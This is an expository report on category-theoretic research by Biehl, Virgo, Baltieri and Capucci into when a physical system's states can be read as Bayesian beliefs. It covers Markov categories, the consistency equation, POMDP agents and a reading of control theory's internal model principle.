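# Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci on beliefs, models and agency in category theory

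## The question, the researchers and the mathematics they use

Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci study when an observer can consistently describe a physical system as having beliefs about its surroundings, a question at the border of mathematics and the philosophy of mind. They answer it with definitions and theorems from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together, and particularly from the part that deals with probability. Their central notion is the interpretation map, a function that assigns to each state of a system a belief about something outside that system.

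Suppose an observer knows every state a system can be in and how each input from outside changes that state. This physical description is complete, but it contains no beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when the observer can still say that the system performs inference, so that its states amount to something like knowledge of the outside world. The observer has some choice, since one system may admit several interpretations, but the system's dynamics rule out many others.

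### The researchers and their papers

Biehl works at Cross Labs, part of the Tokyo company Cross Compass. His doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), dealt with a related problem, how to find agents inside Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one). He proposed picking out patterns in space and time whose parts all make one another more probable. Virgo holds posts at the University of Hertfordshire and at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo. Baltieri, chief researcher at the Tokyo company Araya, has a background in artificial life, neuroscience and AI. Capucci, according to the collaborative mathematics wiki nLab, applies category theory to systems theory and cybernetics. He trained at the University of Strathclyde and now works independently. His project on specification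 languages for systems is listed under *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the British government research funding agency ARIA.

Virgo and Biehl led a project from November 2021 to July 2024, funded by the John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy. They wrote in the project's summary, *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, that they wanted to map how a physical system's properties bear on the ways one can interpret it as an agent. They hoped this would help in understanding the relationship between mind and matter. They also planned to develop a theory of how complex agents arise from simpler components.

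The 2021 paper, which Virgo and Biehl wrote with Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex, introduced the interpretation map for systems that take in inputs but do not act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added actions and goals. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard formal description of choosing well when part of the situation is hidden.) *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) worked out the mathematical structure of belief updating. Baltieri and Capucci then joined. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, March 2025) connected the interpretation map to a family of results in control theory showing that, under stated assumptions, a successful controller contains a model of what disturbs it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied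 Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, August 2025) proved a new version of Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

### Dennett's intentional stance, and a different test

The team starts from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what such an agent would do. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance when they think "it wants my queen". Someone taking the physical stance would instead predict what the machine will do from the laws that govern its parts. Taking the intentional stance does not require believing that the thing really reasons. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) points out that an agent may be unaware of the rationale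 behind its own behaviour, for instance when the behaviour came from learning rather than planning.

Biehl and Virgo read Dennett as saying that one should interpret a system as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour better than the physical stance does. Researchers have tried to quantify that comparison. In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) described a method by Orseau, McGill and Legg that looks for the goal that best explains a system's behaviour, then compares this explanation with the simplest description that mentions no goals. Baltieri thought it was unclear whether a different choice of goals or predictors would change the result.

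Biehl and Virgo replace the comparison with a check for consistency. They assume that the observer knows the physical dynamics, and ask whether one can assign beliefs to the physical states so that the beliefs change as they should whenever the states change. Suppose that, under an observer's reading of a device, a coin never moves and one state of the device means certainty that the coin is under the left cup. If an input that carries no information about the coin puts the device into a state that means certainty about the right cup, the reading fails, even if it predicts the device's behaviour rather well.

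This check has a definite answer, which does not depend on who is predicting or with what resources. But it assumes full knowledge, which Biehl and Virgo themselves call a strong assumption. Nobody has the transition table of a brain, for example. A reading can also be consistent without being useful, since predictive value is no longer part of the check. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues hold that although the observer chooses the reading, the patterns in the dynamics that make it possible are real properties of the system. McGregor and Virgo also worked on *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a separate attempt to make Dennett's idea precise, which deals with stochastic processes.

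### Systems and Markov kernels

A system, or machine, consists of a set of states X, a set of inputs S, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state x and an input s. In the simplest case, the rule is an ordinary function, so x and s determine the next state x′. If the next state is random, the rule is a Markov kernel, which gives a probability for each possible next state. Some systems also produce outputs, which can be interpreted as actions.

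A Markov kernel from a set A to a set B is a function f that assigns to each a in A a probability distribution over B. The notation f(b | a) means the probability that f gives to b on input a. Unlike a conditional probability, a kernel doesn't require a distribution over A, and it is defined even for inputs that have probability zero under such a distribution. If A and B are finite, f is a table of probabilities with one column for each input, and each column sums to 1.

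Kernels compose. Let a noisy wire deliver a bit intact with probability 0.9 and flip it otherwise. Through two such wires in a row, a 1 arrives as a 1 if neither wire flips it or if both do, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In general, for f from A to B and g from B to C,

(f ; g)(c | a) = Σ_b f(b | a) g(c | b),

which is the rule for multiplying matrices. A probability distribution on its own also counts as a kernel, one whose input set has a single member.

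### Markov categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows end to end. Composition must be associative, and each object must have an identity arrow that changes nothing. Finite sets and the Markov kernels between them form a category called FinStoch.

In 2020 the mathematician Tobias Fritz turned further structure in FinStoch into axioms. A category that satisfies them is called a Markov category. Its arrows can run in parallel as well as in sequence. In FinStoch, parallel kernels act independently, so their probabilities multiply. Every object has a copy arrow, which turns a value a into the pair (a, a), and a delete arrow, which discards the value. Copying a value and deleting one of the copies must leave the value unchanged, and swapping the two copies must make no difference. Running any process and deleting its result must be the same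 as deleting its input. In FinStoch, this last law means that probabilities sum to 1.

The copy arrow makes it possible to define "deterministic". If you roll a fair die once and write the result down twice, you get two sixes with probability 1/6, but if you roll the die twice, the probability is 1/36. So copying the output of a random process is different from running the process twice on copies of its input. For an ordinary function the two are the same, because the same input always gives the same output. An arrow f in a Markov category is defined as deterministic if f followed by copy equals copy followed by two parallel instances of f. This definition doesn't use numbers, so it also makes sense where there are no probabilities.

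Rel+ is a Markov category of that sort, and Baltieri and colleagues use it for their main result. Its objects are sets. An arrow from A to B assigns to each a in A a non-empty subset of B, the outcomes that can occur. The composite of f and g assigns to a every c that g allows from some b that f allows from a. This account of uncertainty is possibilistic, meaning that it records what can happen but not how likely it is. A die roll becomes the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Copying the result of one roll gives six possible pairs, while rolling twice gives thirty-six, so the die still fails the test for determinism. In both categories the deterministic arrows are exactly the ordinary functions.

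Continuous quantities require a third category, BorelStoch, in which integrals replace the sums. Much of the reasoning carries over unchanged, which is a good part of the reason for working so abstractly.

### String diagrams and Bayes' rule

A string diagram is a picture of a composite process, read from left to right. Wires stand for sets, and boxes stand for arrows, which transform the values that come in along the wires. Boxes joined by a wire run in sequence, and boxes drawn one above the other run in parallel. A black dot stands for copying where a wire splits in two and for deletion where a wire ends. A box with no wire on its left is a probability distribution or, in Rel+, a non-empty set. The team draws deterministic arrows as square boxes and rounds the edges of boxes that may involve chance. The wires can bend and stretch freely as long as none turns back to the left. The diagrams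 are formal expressions, so redrawing one according to the rules counts as a proof.

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of an observation, becomes an equation between two such pictures. Let p be a prior distribution over hidden states h, and let f be the kernel that produces an observation s from h. In the left-hand picture, p produces h and a dot copies it; one copy leaves the diagram, while the other passes through f and leaves as s. In the right-hand picture, p and f run in sequence to produce s, and a dot copies s; one copy leaves, while the other passes through a new box f† and leaves as h. If the two pictures are equal, f† is a Bayesian inversion of f with respect to p. In FinStoch the equation is

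p(h) f(s | h) = q(s) f†(h | s), where q(s) = Σ_h p(h) f(s | h).

Dividing by q(s) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form, with f†(h | s) as the posterior probability of h. If q(s) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of f†(h | s), so the posterior after an impossible observation is arbitrary.

Suppose someone else rolls a fair die and truthfully reports that the number is even, and call this report s. The prior gives each face probability 1/6 and q(even) is 1/2, so the posterior probability of 2 is (1/6 × 1) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3, and likewise for 4 and 6. In Rel+, the same diagram picks out {2, 4, 6}, the members of the prior set that could have led to the report.

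An unreliable report still changes the belief in FinStoch, but not in Rel+. If the report is wrong one time in ten, whatever the face, the posterior in FinStoch is 0.3 for each even number and about 0.033 for each odd one. In Rel+, all six faces stay possible. An observation can sharpen a possibilistic belief only by ruling something out, which is the main drawback of dropping the probabilities.

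### Hidden states that change

A die that has landed stays as it is, but most hidden states of interest change over time, and updating beliefs about them as observations arrive is Bayesian filtering. A hidden Markov model κ now takes the place of f. Given the current hidden state h, it assigns a probability κ(h′, s | h) to each combination of a next hidden state h′ and an observation s. After observing s, the new belief is

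p′(h′) = Σ_h p(h) κ(h′, s | h) ÷ Σ_{h, h″} p(h) κ(h″, s | h).

Engineers rarely compute this sum from scratch at every step. In the Kalman filter, which Virgo gives as an example of enormous practical importance, the belief is always a Gaussian (a bell curve, possibly in several dimensions), so a device only needs to store and update the curve's parameters. The device's state x then represents a belief ψ(x), where ψ is the interpretation map. An engineer begins with κ and designs a device to suit it, whereas Biehl and his co-authors begin with the device and ask whether any ψ and κ would let its states be interpreted as beliefs.

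The papers all write ψ for the interpretation map but differ in their other symbols. From here on, this report uses the notation in the first row of the table.

| | System state | Input | Hidden state | Model of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation here | x | s | h | κ |
| Virgo and colleagues, 2021 | y | s | h | κ |
| Biehl and Virgo, 2022 | m | i | h | κ |
| Baltieri and colleagues, March 2025 | θ | y | x | κ |
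| Virgo and colleagues, August 2025 | x | s | z | f |

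## When a system's states can be read as beliefs

An observer who reads a system's states as beliefs has to supply an interpretation map ψ and a hidden Markov model κ whose observations are the system's inputs. Here ψ(h | x) is the probability of hidden state h under the belief assigned to system state x. Virgo and colleagues (2021) call the pair a Bayesian filtering interpretation if it satisfies the consistency equation. A system with such an interpretation is a reasoner.

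### The consistency equation

A belief about the present hidden state, combined with κ, yields a belief about what comes next. If the system is in state x, the probability that the next hidden state is h′ and that input s arrives is

P(h′, s | x) = Σ_h ψ(h | x) κ(h′, s | h).

Summing over h′ gives P(s | x), the probability of the input alone. These are probabilities under the observer's reading, and the real inputs may arrive with quite different frequencies. In the finite case, the consistency equation is

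P(h′, s | x) = P(s | x) ψ(h′ | x′), whenever input s can take the system from x to x′.

If P(s | x) is positive, dividing by it turns the equation into the filtering formula. The belief assigned to the new state x′ is then exactly the belief assigned to x, updated by Bayes' rule. If the system updates at random, the equation has to hold for every x′ that could follow, and the condition is the same however improbable the transition is.

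For continuous quantities, Virgo and colleagues write the requirement as an equality between two string diagrams, each describing a way of sampling. In the first, you sample the next hidden state and the next input together from the attributed belief, then feed the input to the system. In the second, you sample only the input, feed it to the system, and then sample the hidden state from the belief assigned to the system's new state. Both procedures must give the same joint distribution.

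The equation concerns a single step. For deterministic systems, they proved that if it holds, then after any sequence of inputs with positive probability under the reading, the belief assigned to the final state is the correct one given the whole sequence. They expect the same for systems that update at random.

### Conjugate priors in reverse

The definition grew out of conjugate priors, a standard tool of statistics. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate a coin's bias r, the probability of heads, and starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting distribution is Beta(1, 1), a member of the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to r^(α−1) (1−r)^(β−1). Each toss changes the whole distribution over r, but the statistician only has to add 1 to α for heads or 1 to β for tails. One head and three tails therefore lead to Beta(2, 4), which has mean 1/3.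 The Beta family is called a conjugate prior for coin tosses because updating a Beta distribution on a toss always gives another Beta distribution.

Jacobs (2017), in *A Channel-Based Perspective on Conjugate Priors*, found that textbooks explain conjugacy loosely, usually by saying that the posterior has the same form as the prior. He made the rule for updating the parameters part of the definition. A family of distributions is conjugate to a model, in his sense, if some function takes the old parameters and an observation to new parameters that always give the Bayesian posterior.

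This is the consistency equation for a deterministic system whose hidden state never changes. The parameters (α, β) are the system's state, the Beta family is ψ, and adding 1 is the physical dynamics. Every known conjugate prior is therefore also an example of a reasoner. Virgo and colleagues reverse the statistician's search by starting with the update rule and asking which families and models fit it.

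### A counter and two hypotheses

One of their examples is a counter whose state is an integer k. Each input s is either +1 or −1 and changes k to k + s. The observer interprets the counter as weighing two hypotheses about where its inputs come from. Under h+, each input is +1 with probability 0.75, and under h−, each input is −1 with probability 0.75. Successive inputs are independent under either hypothesis, and which hypothesis is true doesn't change over time.

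Let k = 0 mean that the two hypotheses are equally likely. An input of +1 is three times as probable under h+ as under h−, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on h+ by 3. An input of −1 divides them by 3. The odds therefore depend only on how many more +1s than −1s have arrived, which is k, and they equal 3^k. As a probability,

ψ(h+ | k) = 3^k / (1 + 3^k).

For k = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. To check a downward step, suppose −1 arrives at k = 2. The probability that h+ is true and −1 arrives is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the total probability of −1 is 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, so the posterior probability of h+ is 0.225 ÷ 0.3 = 0.75. The counter moves to k = 1, where ψ also gives h+ a probability of 0.75.

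The counter can be read this way only for some pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the observer replaces h− with a fair coin. A +1 followed by a −1 has probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 under h+ and 0.25 under the fair coin, so the two inputs together favour the fair coin. But they return the counter to its starting state, and ψ can assign only one belief to that state. The reading therefore fails unless the attributed belief was certain of one hypothesis from the start. Keeping h+ and h− but replacing 0.75 with 0.6 in both does work, and the odds become 1.5^k.

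A second machine counts the two inputs separately. Its state is a pair (i, j), which starts at (1, 1); +1 raises i and −1 raises j. The difference i − j changes exactly as k does, so the observer can subtract and then apply the old ψ to get the same two-hypothesis reading. An observer can also interpret (i, j) as a Beta(i, j) belief about the bias of a coin, where the bias is the probability of +1.

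Both readings are consistent, but the same device has different expectations under each. In states (3, 1) and (12, 10), the difference i − j is 2, so under the inherited reading h+ has probability 0.9 in both, and the next input is +1 with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Under the Beta reading, that probability is i/(i + j), which is 0.75 in state (3, 1) and about 0.55 in state (12, 10).

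### How much the equation leaves open

Measuring the machine's dynamics more carefully won't decide between two consistent readings. Virgo and colleagues allow that the wider context might do so, for example if a designer intended one reading or evolution selected for it.

The attributed beliefs also don't have to be true, because the equation doesn't include the actual environment. If the counter's input strictly alternates between +1 and −1, the belief in h+ will alternate between 0.5 and 0.75 for ever. Anyone watching the inputs would notice the pattern, but no state of the counter represents it. Virgo and colleagues wanted their definition to allow this, since a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are wrong.

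They call an input subjectively impossible if the attributed belief gives it probability zero. The posterior after such an input is arbitrary, as it is after any impossible observation. They illustrate this with a machine that has three states and two inputs, each of which reveals the hidden state. One machine state means complete uncertainty, and the other two mean certainty about one hidden state or the other. If the machine is in a state of certainty and receives the contrary input, it may move to any state, even at random. They compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and suggest that a stricter definition could leave some states without a belief.

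An observer has considerable freedom in how to interpret the states. For example, they could interpret every state as certainty that the next input will be +1. They would then have to check only the transitions that +1 causes, and anything the machine did on −1 would be compatible with the interpretation.

Randomness in the machine has the opposite effect. If every input can take every state of a finite machine to every state, the machine has only trivial interpretations. For any state x and input s with P(s | x) above zero, the consistency equation sets ψ(h′ | x′) equal to P(h′, s | x) ÷ P(s | x) for every state x′. That fraction doesn't depend on x′, so all states receive the same belief.

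The size of the transition probabilities is irrelevant, so a little noise has the same effect as a lot. If the three-state machine has even a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into any of its states at each step, it has no informative interpretation. Finite memory is also a problem, because a real counter has a largest number it can hold, and once it gets there, a further +1 should triple the odds but changes nothing. The requirement that updating be exact is probably the definition's most serious weakness as an account of physical devices. Virgo and colleagues thought approximate updating should have its own consistency equation, but left that to future work.

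### Adding goals and actions

A reasoner takes in information but does not act on it. Biehl and Virgo used partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) to describe action. A POMDP consists of hidden states h, actions a, observations s, a model κ(h′, s | h, a) of how the next hidden state and the observation depend on the current state and action, and a reward r(h, a). The task is to choose actions that maximise the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and γ is between 0 and 1.

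Whoever faces the task can't see h, so they keep a belief b and update it by the filtering formula, with the chosen action now included in κ. The best total they can expect from b onwards, V(b), satisfies the Bellman equation

V(b) = max_a [ Σ_h b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σ_s P(s | b, a) V(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation s. The first term is the expected reward now, and the second is the discounted value of being in a new state of belief. An optimal policy π* assigns to each belief an action that attains the maximum.

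Now take a machine that produces the output ω(x) in state x. Biehl and Virgo say that it can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. The map ψ and the model κ must satisfy the consistency equation, with ω(x) as the action. And in every state,

ω(x) = π*(ψ(x)),

so that the machine's output is the best action for someone who holds the belief assigned to that state. They propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The machine never receives the rewards as inputs, and neither the rewards nor the hidden states need to exist physically. The actions have to be optimal only by the attributed model, and may be poor ones in the real environment.

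The counter shows how an observer might find a goal. Suppose it outputs "plus" when k is 2 or more and "minus" otherwise, and that these outputs don't affect its inputs. If the reward is 1 for naming the true hypothesis and 0 for naming the false one, the counter isn't optimal, because at k = 1 the belief in h+ is already 0.75 and "plus" is the better answer. But suppose "minus" always earns 0, while "plus" earns 1 if h+ is true and loses 5 if it is false. With belief b in h+, the expected reward for "plus" is b − 5(1 − b) = 6b − 5, which is positive only if b exceeds 5/6. The belief is 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2, so the counter solves this POMDP, and the observer can describe it as cautious. If instead the reward is the same whatever happens, every action is optimal, so goals can be trivial just as beliefs can.

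The actions in this example influence nothing. Biehl and Virgo also give a harder example, in which each action changes how the hidden state evolves. It is based on a problem that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine outputs one action when m is below 0.1188 and the other when m is higher.

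Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating and strictly optimal action. By this definition, a chess program that plays well but sometimes misses the best move doesn't solve the problem of winning at chess. An observer would have to find some other goal, or other beliefs, that made its mistakes optimal. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision, not realism, and they expect other assumptions to lead to other notions of an agent.

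### The ideal filter

Virgo showed in 2023 that the consistency equation comes out of a general construction. The construction takes any model κ and builds its ideal filter, a machine whose states are all the probability distributions over the hidden states and which moves between them by Bayesian updating. The ideal filter outputs a prediction of the next observation, drawn at random from its current belief. This output and the input together determine the next state, except after outputs of probability zero. Virgo calls machines with this property unifilar, a term from the study of stochastic processes.

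Virgo proved that this construction is one half of an adjunction, a pairing of two translations between kinds of mathematical object. The other half treats a unifilar machine as a machine in general. This means that a unifilar machine tracks κ correctly exactly when there is a map, called an interpretation map, from its states to the ideal filter's states that keeps the two machines in step.

For the two hypotheses about the counter's inputs, the ideal filter has a state for every probability between 0 and 1. The counter uses only some of these, including 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but it moves between them as the ideal filter would. A Kalman filter likewise uses only the Gaussian beliefs. Conjugate priors are the case where the hidden state stays fixed. The theorem explains why these devices share a structure, but it takes κ as given, so it doesn't help an observer who has only the device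 and must choose a model.

### The free energy principle, and outward behaviour alone

The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats a system's internal states as standing for probability distributions over the outside world, but the model comes from a different source. In the versions that Virgo and colleagues examined in 2021, theorists start with equations for the system and its environment together, and assume that the whole has a stationary distribution, one that stays the same over time. They derive the model from that distribution, then assign each internal state a Gaussian belief centred roughly on the external state that usually goes with it.

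The attributed model therefore comes from the true environment, whereas the consistency equation allows the model to differ from that environment and does not assume stationarity. The free energy principle has the advantage of covering approximate inference and continuous time. Virgo and colleagues did not know whether it satisfies some consistency equation of its own. They thought the free energy principle's central idea might help an observer choose among many consistent readings, because the observer could prefer the one whose model best matches the real environment.

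McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe a system only by its outward behaviour, without referring to internal states. This behaviour is the probability of each output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. The observer then looks for an imagined environment, with a signal for success, in which this behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once. That environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal.

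Beliefs attributed in this way follow a slightly altered Bayes' rule, which also conditions on success not having happened yet. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9, but its sensors don't register whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, while action B would bring a first success if it failed. Since one success is enough, the system should choose B, as if it were certain that the first step had failed.

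McGregor and colleagues also proved that a system's behaviour is deterministic exactly when some environment makes it the only optimal behaviour. For any deterministic system, one can construct such an environment by making any departure from what the system actually does permanently ruin its chances of success. A rock that does nothing would then count as pursuing the goal of doing nothing. This result casts doubt on whether behaviour alone can distinguish agents from other things. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the companion paper, concedes that the framework has no way to rank one attribution above another, and suggests that limits on a system's memory and computing power may eventually provide a way to do so.

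## How a controller's internal model becomes a set of beliefs

The internal model principle, as the Toronto control theorist Wonham put it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), is that a good controller contains a model of whatever produces the signals it has to follow. In a car's cruise control, for example, a component called an integrator adds up the speed error over time, and the running total sets the extra throttle. On a long, even hill, the error is zero once the speed is right, so the total stays constant, like the slope, and the car keeps the extra throttle it needs. Wonham gives the integrator as the familiar case of an internal model, here a model of a constant signal.

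In control theory, the car is called the plant, the cruise control is the controller, and the hill is the environment, which disturbs the plant or sets the signal to follow. Many cognitive scientists also think that brains contain internal models, but they often mean Bayesian beliefs about hidden causes. In March 2025, Baltieri and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of internal model are formally connected. They found that every model in the control-theory sense gives rise to an interpretation map, though of a rather special kind.

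### A controller that follows odd and even

A small example is enough to show how this works. The environment's state e runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again at 0. The plant's state p is an error, either 0 or 1, and the target is p = 0. The controller's state c is also 0 or 1. The parity of e is 0 if e is even and 1 if e is odd. At each step all three change together:

- e moves on to the next number in the cycle.
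- p becomes 1 if p was 0 and c differed from the parity of e. Otherwise p becomes 0.
- c flips if p was 0 and stays the same if p was 1.

The controller receives p but never receives e. Here is what happens from one of the slowest starts:

| Step | e | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1 the error is already 0, but c doesn't match the parity of e, so the error returns. From step 3 onwards c always matches, and p stays at 0. Every other starting combination reaches this pattern in three steps or fewer. After that, only four of the sixteen possible combinations (e, p, c) occur: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1).

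### What control theorists mean by a model

Suppose a system without inputs has states h and moves from h to u(h) at each step. A second system without inputs has states x and moves from x to v(x). The second system models the first if there is a function μ from the states h to the states x with two properties. It must be surjective, meaning that every x is μ(h) for at least one h. It must also respect the dynamics, so that for every h,

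μ(u(h)) = v(μ(h)).

Letting the first system take a step and then looking up the corresponding x gives the same result as looking up x first and then letting the second system take a step. In the example, μ sends each environment state to its parity. Moving e on by one changes its parity, and c flips at every step once the error is gone, so the equation holds. The model is coarse because c is 0 both when e is 0 and when e is 2.

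Baltieri and colleagues extend the definition to systems with inputs by requiring μ to be surjective on inputs too, so only a system without inputs can model a system without inputs. They also stress that a model in this sense is a map in an engineer's description of the two systems, not a component someone could find by opening the controller.

### Four assumptions

Baltieri and colleagues derive the internal model principle from four assumptions:

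1. The whole system consists of an environment that runs by itself, a plant that responds to the environment and the controller, and a controller that responds to the plant.
2. From every starting state, the whole system ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and that lies within the target. These are the regulated states.
3. Once the system is in a regulated state, the controller runs without input, so its next state depends only on its present one.
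4. Each environment state that occurs among the regulated states occurs in exactly one of them.

The example satisfies all four. The regulated states are the four combinations listed above, and since p is 0 in each of them, the controller's rule reduces to flipping c. Each value of e occurs once.

The controller must run without input so that it can count as a model of the environment. The environment has no inputs, so a controller that takes them, as controllers normally do, could not count as a model of it.

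Baltieri and colleagues conclude from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole regulated system, which includes the controller itself. The map μ takes (e, p, c) to c, and it respects the dynamics because the next c depends only on the current c.

With the fourth assumption, the environment's state determines the full regulated state, which in turn determines c. Combining these steps gives a map from e to c, so the controller models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues present this as a reformulation of the principle in Hepburn and Wonham's *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984), which concerned nonlinear systems whose states form a smooth space. They consider their own result about the whole regulated system stronger, because it needs otherwise the same assumptions but not the fourth, which is a strong one.

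Wonham reaches a stronger conclusion in a similar setting of plain sets and functions. He also assumes detectability, meaning that one could work out the environment's state by watching the controller's states for long enough. The map from environment to controller is then one-to-one, and the controller contains a complete copy of the environment's dynamics. The parity controller does not satisfy detectability, since c runs through 0, 1, 0, 1 whether e started at 0 or at 2.

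The condition can be met by replacing the environment with its observable part, as Wonham allows. Here that means merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Alfred Harwood, who explains Wonham's theorem in *The internal model principle*, defends detectability on the same grounds, arguing that it is unreasonable to expect a controller to model a difference that never affects what it does.

### How realistic the assumptions are

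A controller that works by error feedback responds to the gap between the plant's state and the target. When the gap is zero, it has nothing to respond to, which is the usual reason for assuming that it runs without input once on target. Baltieri and colleagues call the assumption a strong one that plenty of control strategies violate. Their example is a controller that has to cope with noise and whose target allows some margin for error. An autopilot that keeps a ship within two degrees of its course through gusts regulates well, but the theorem does not apply to it because it has to keep moving the rudder even while the ship is on course.

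Harwood makes a similar complaint in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*. In many real control systems the error becomes small without ever reaching zero. One could count small errors as zero, but in some systems they might build up and eventually matter. He adds that the controller's response to its surroundings when it is off target seems more important than its independence from them when it is on target, because the response brings the system back.

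Wonham does argue for the assumption. Suppose regulation must stay perfect when the parameters of the environment and the plant vary, and this variation can put the environment and the plant into any state while the controller's state stays fixed. The controller's next state must then be the same in all these cases, so it can depend only on the controller's present state. An engineer who demands this much robustness therefore doesn't need to assume the independence separately. But the argument still assumes perfect regulation, which the autopilot in the gusts never achieves.

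Baltieri and colleagues are more critical of the assumption that regulated states and environment states match one to one, which they find difficult to motivate in practice. Adding a second bit that never changes and affects nothing to the parity controller is enough to break the match. Regulation works as before, but each value of e now occurs in two regulated states, one for each value of the extra bit. The controller still models the whole regulated system, but because e no longer determines the controller's state, it doesn't follow that the controller models the environment.

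### Turning the model around

A model assigns a state of the controller to each state of the thing modelled. An interpretation map has to go the other way, from the controller's states to beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues obtain one by collecting all the hidden states that the model sends to the same place:

ψ(x) = {h : μ(h) = x}.

In the example, ψ(0) = {0, 2} and ψ(1) = {1, 3}. This is what someone could conclude about e if they knew only the model and the value of c. These beliefs are possibilistic, so they belong in Rel+, where a belief has to be a non-empty set. ψ(x) is never empty because μ is surjective.

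The main theorem is that whenever one system without inputs models another, ψ is the interpretation map of a possibilistic filtering interpretation. Such an interpretation also requires observations and a hidden Markov model κ. Baltieri and colleagues let the observation s be the complete present state of the modelled system. The modelling system takes s as input but moves from x to v(x) regardless of its value.

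The consistency equation fails for the obvious choice of κ, the true dynamics, in which the hidden state h produces the observation s = h and then moves to u(h). Suppose the controller is in state c = 0, with attributed belief {0, 2}, and observes 0. Under the true dynamics, this observation implies that the next environment state is 1. But the controller moves to c = 1, whose attributed belief is {1, 3} instead of the correct update, {1}.

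Baltieri and colleagues therefore allow a hidden state to have several possible successors. In their κ, the state h still produces the observation s = h, but it may then move to any h′ for which μ(h′) = μ(u(h)). From 0 the environment may go to 1 or to 3, because μ gives both the same value. Observing 0 now leads to the belief {1, 3}, as it should. The observer thus interprets the controller as believing that the environment is less predictable than it is, since the real environment never goes from 0 to 3. If μ is one-to-one, as in Wonham's theorem, each state has only one possible successor, and every belief is certainty about a single state.

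### Why the theorem holds

In Rel+, the consistency equation requires two sets of pairs (h′, s) to be equal, where h′ is the next hidden state and s is the observation. The first set contains every pair that is possible under the belief ψ(x) and the model κ. The second contains every pair in which s is possible under ψ(x) and h′ belongs to the belief assigned to the system's next state.

Take any observation s that is possible at x. Since s is itself a hidden state in ψ(x), μ(s) = x. The blurred dynamics allow exactly those h′ for which

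μ(h′) = μ(u(s)) = v(μ(s)) = v(x),

where the middle step is the requirement that μ respect the dynamics. These h′ make up the set ψ(v(x)), which is the belief assigned to the next state, so the two sets of pairs are equal.

Baltieri and colleagues prove this with string diagrams, and the crucial step uses a property called positivity. It concerns two-stage processes in which the first result is uncertain but the input completely determines the final result. In a positive Markov category, producing the two results in sequence is equivalent to producing each separately from a copy of the input. Rel+ is positive, although not every Markov category is.

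Here the input is x, and the uncertain first result is a hidden state h drawn from ψ(x). The second stage lets h change under the blurred dynamics and then applies μ. The result is always v(x). By positivity, the diagram that computes v(x) from h equals one that computes it directly from x. Applying ψ to v(x) in both diagrams gives the two sides of the consistency equation.

For a finite system, the result still holds when probabilities are included. An observer could give 0 and 2 a probability of one half each when c = 0, do the same for 1 and 3 when c = 1, and add randomness to the dynamics to match. The consistency equation would hold, but it would also hold for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and nothing in the model favours one split over another.

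### Beliefs that ignore what they observe

Baltieri and colleagues point out two peculiarities of the interpretations that come from models. One is that observations never change the posterior. When c = 0, observing 0 and observing 2 both lead to {1, 3}. The observation reveals the environment's exact state, but the blurring discards whatever the belief did not already contain. This has to happen because the controller runs without input, so its next state cannot depend on the observation.

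Harwood's objection that the principle describes only a correlation concerns the same feature. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* he imagines two accurate clocks in different towns. Each models the other, but if someone smashes one, the other carries on as before. The parity controller, unlike the clocks, responds to a disturbance. If someone pushes the environment from 1 to 2 while c = 1, the error appears and c soon matches the parity again. But this correction happens off target, where the controller responds to its input and the theorem no longer describes it. The interpretation therefore leaves out the only period in which the environment can influence c, which is also the period that looks most like learning from evidence.

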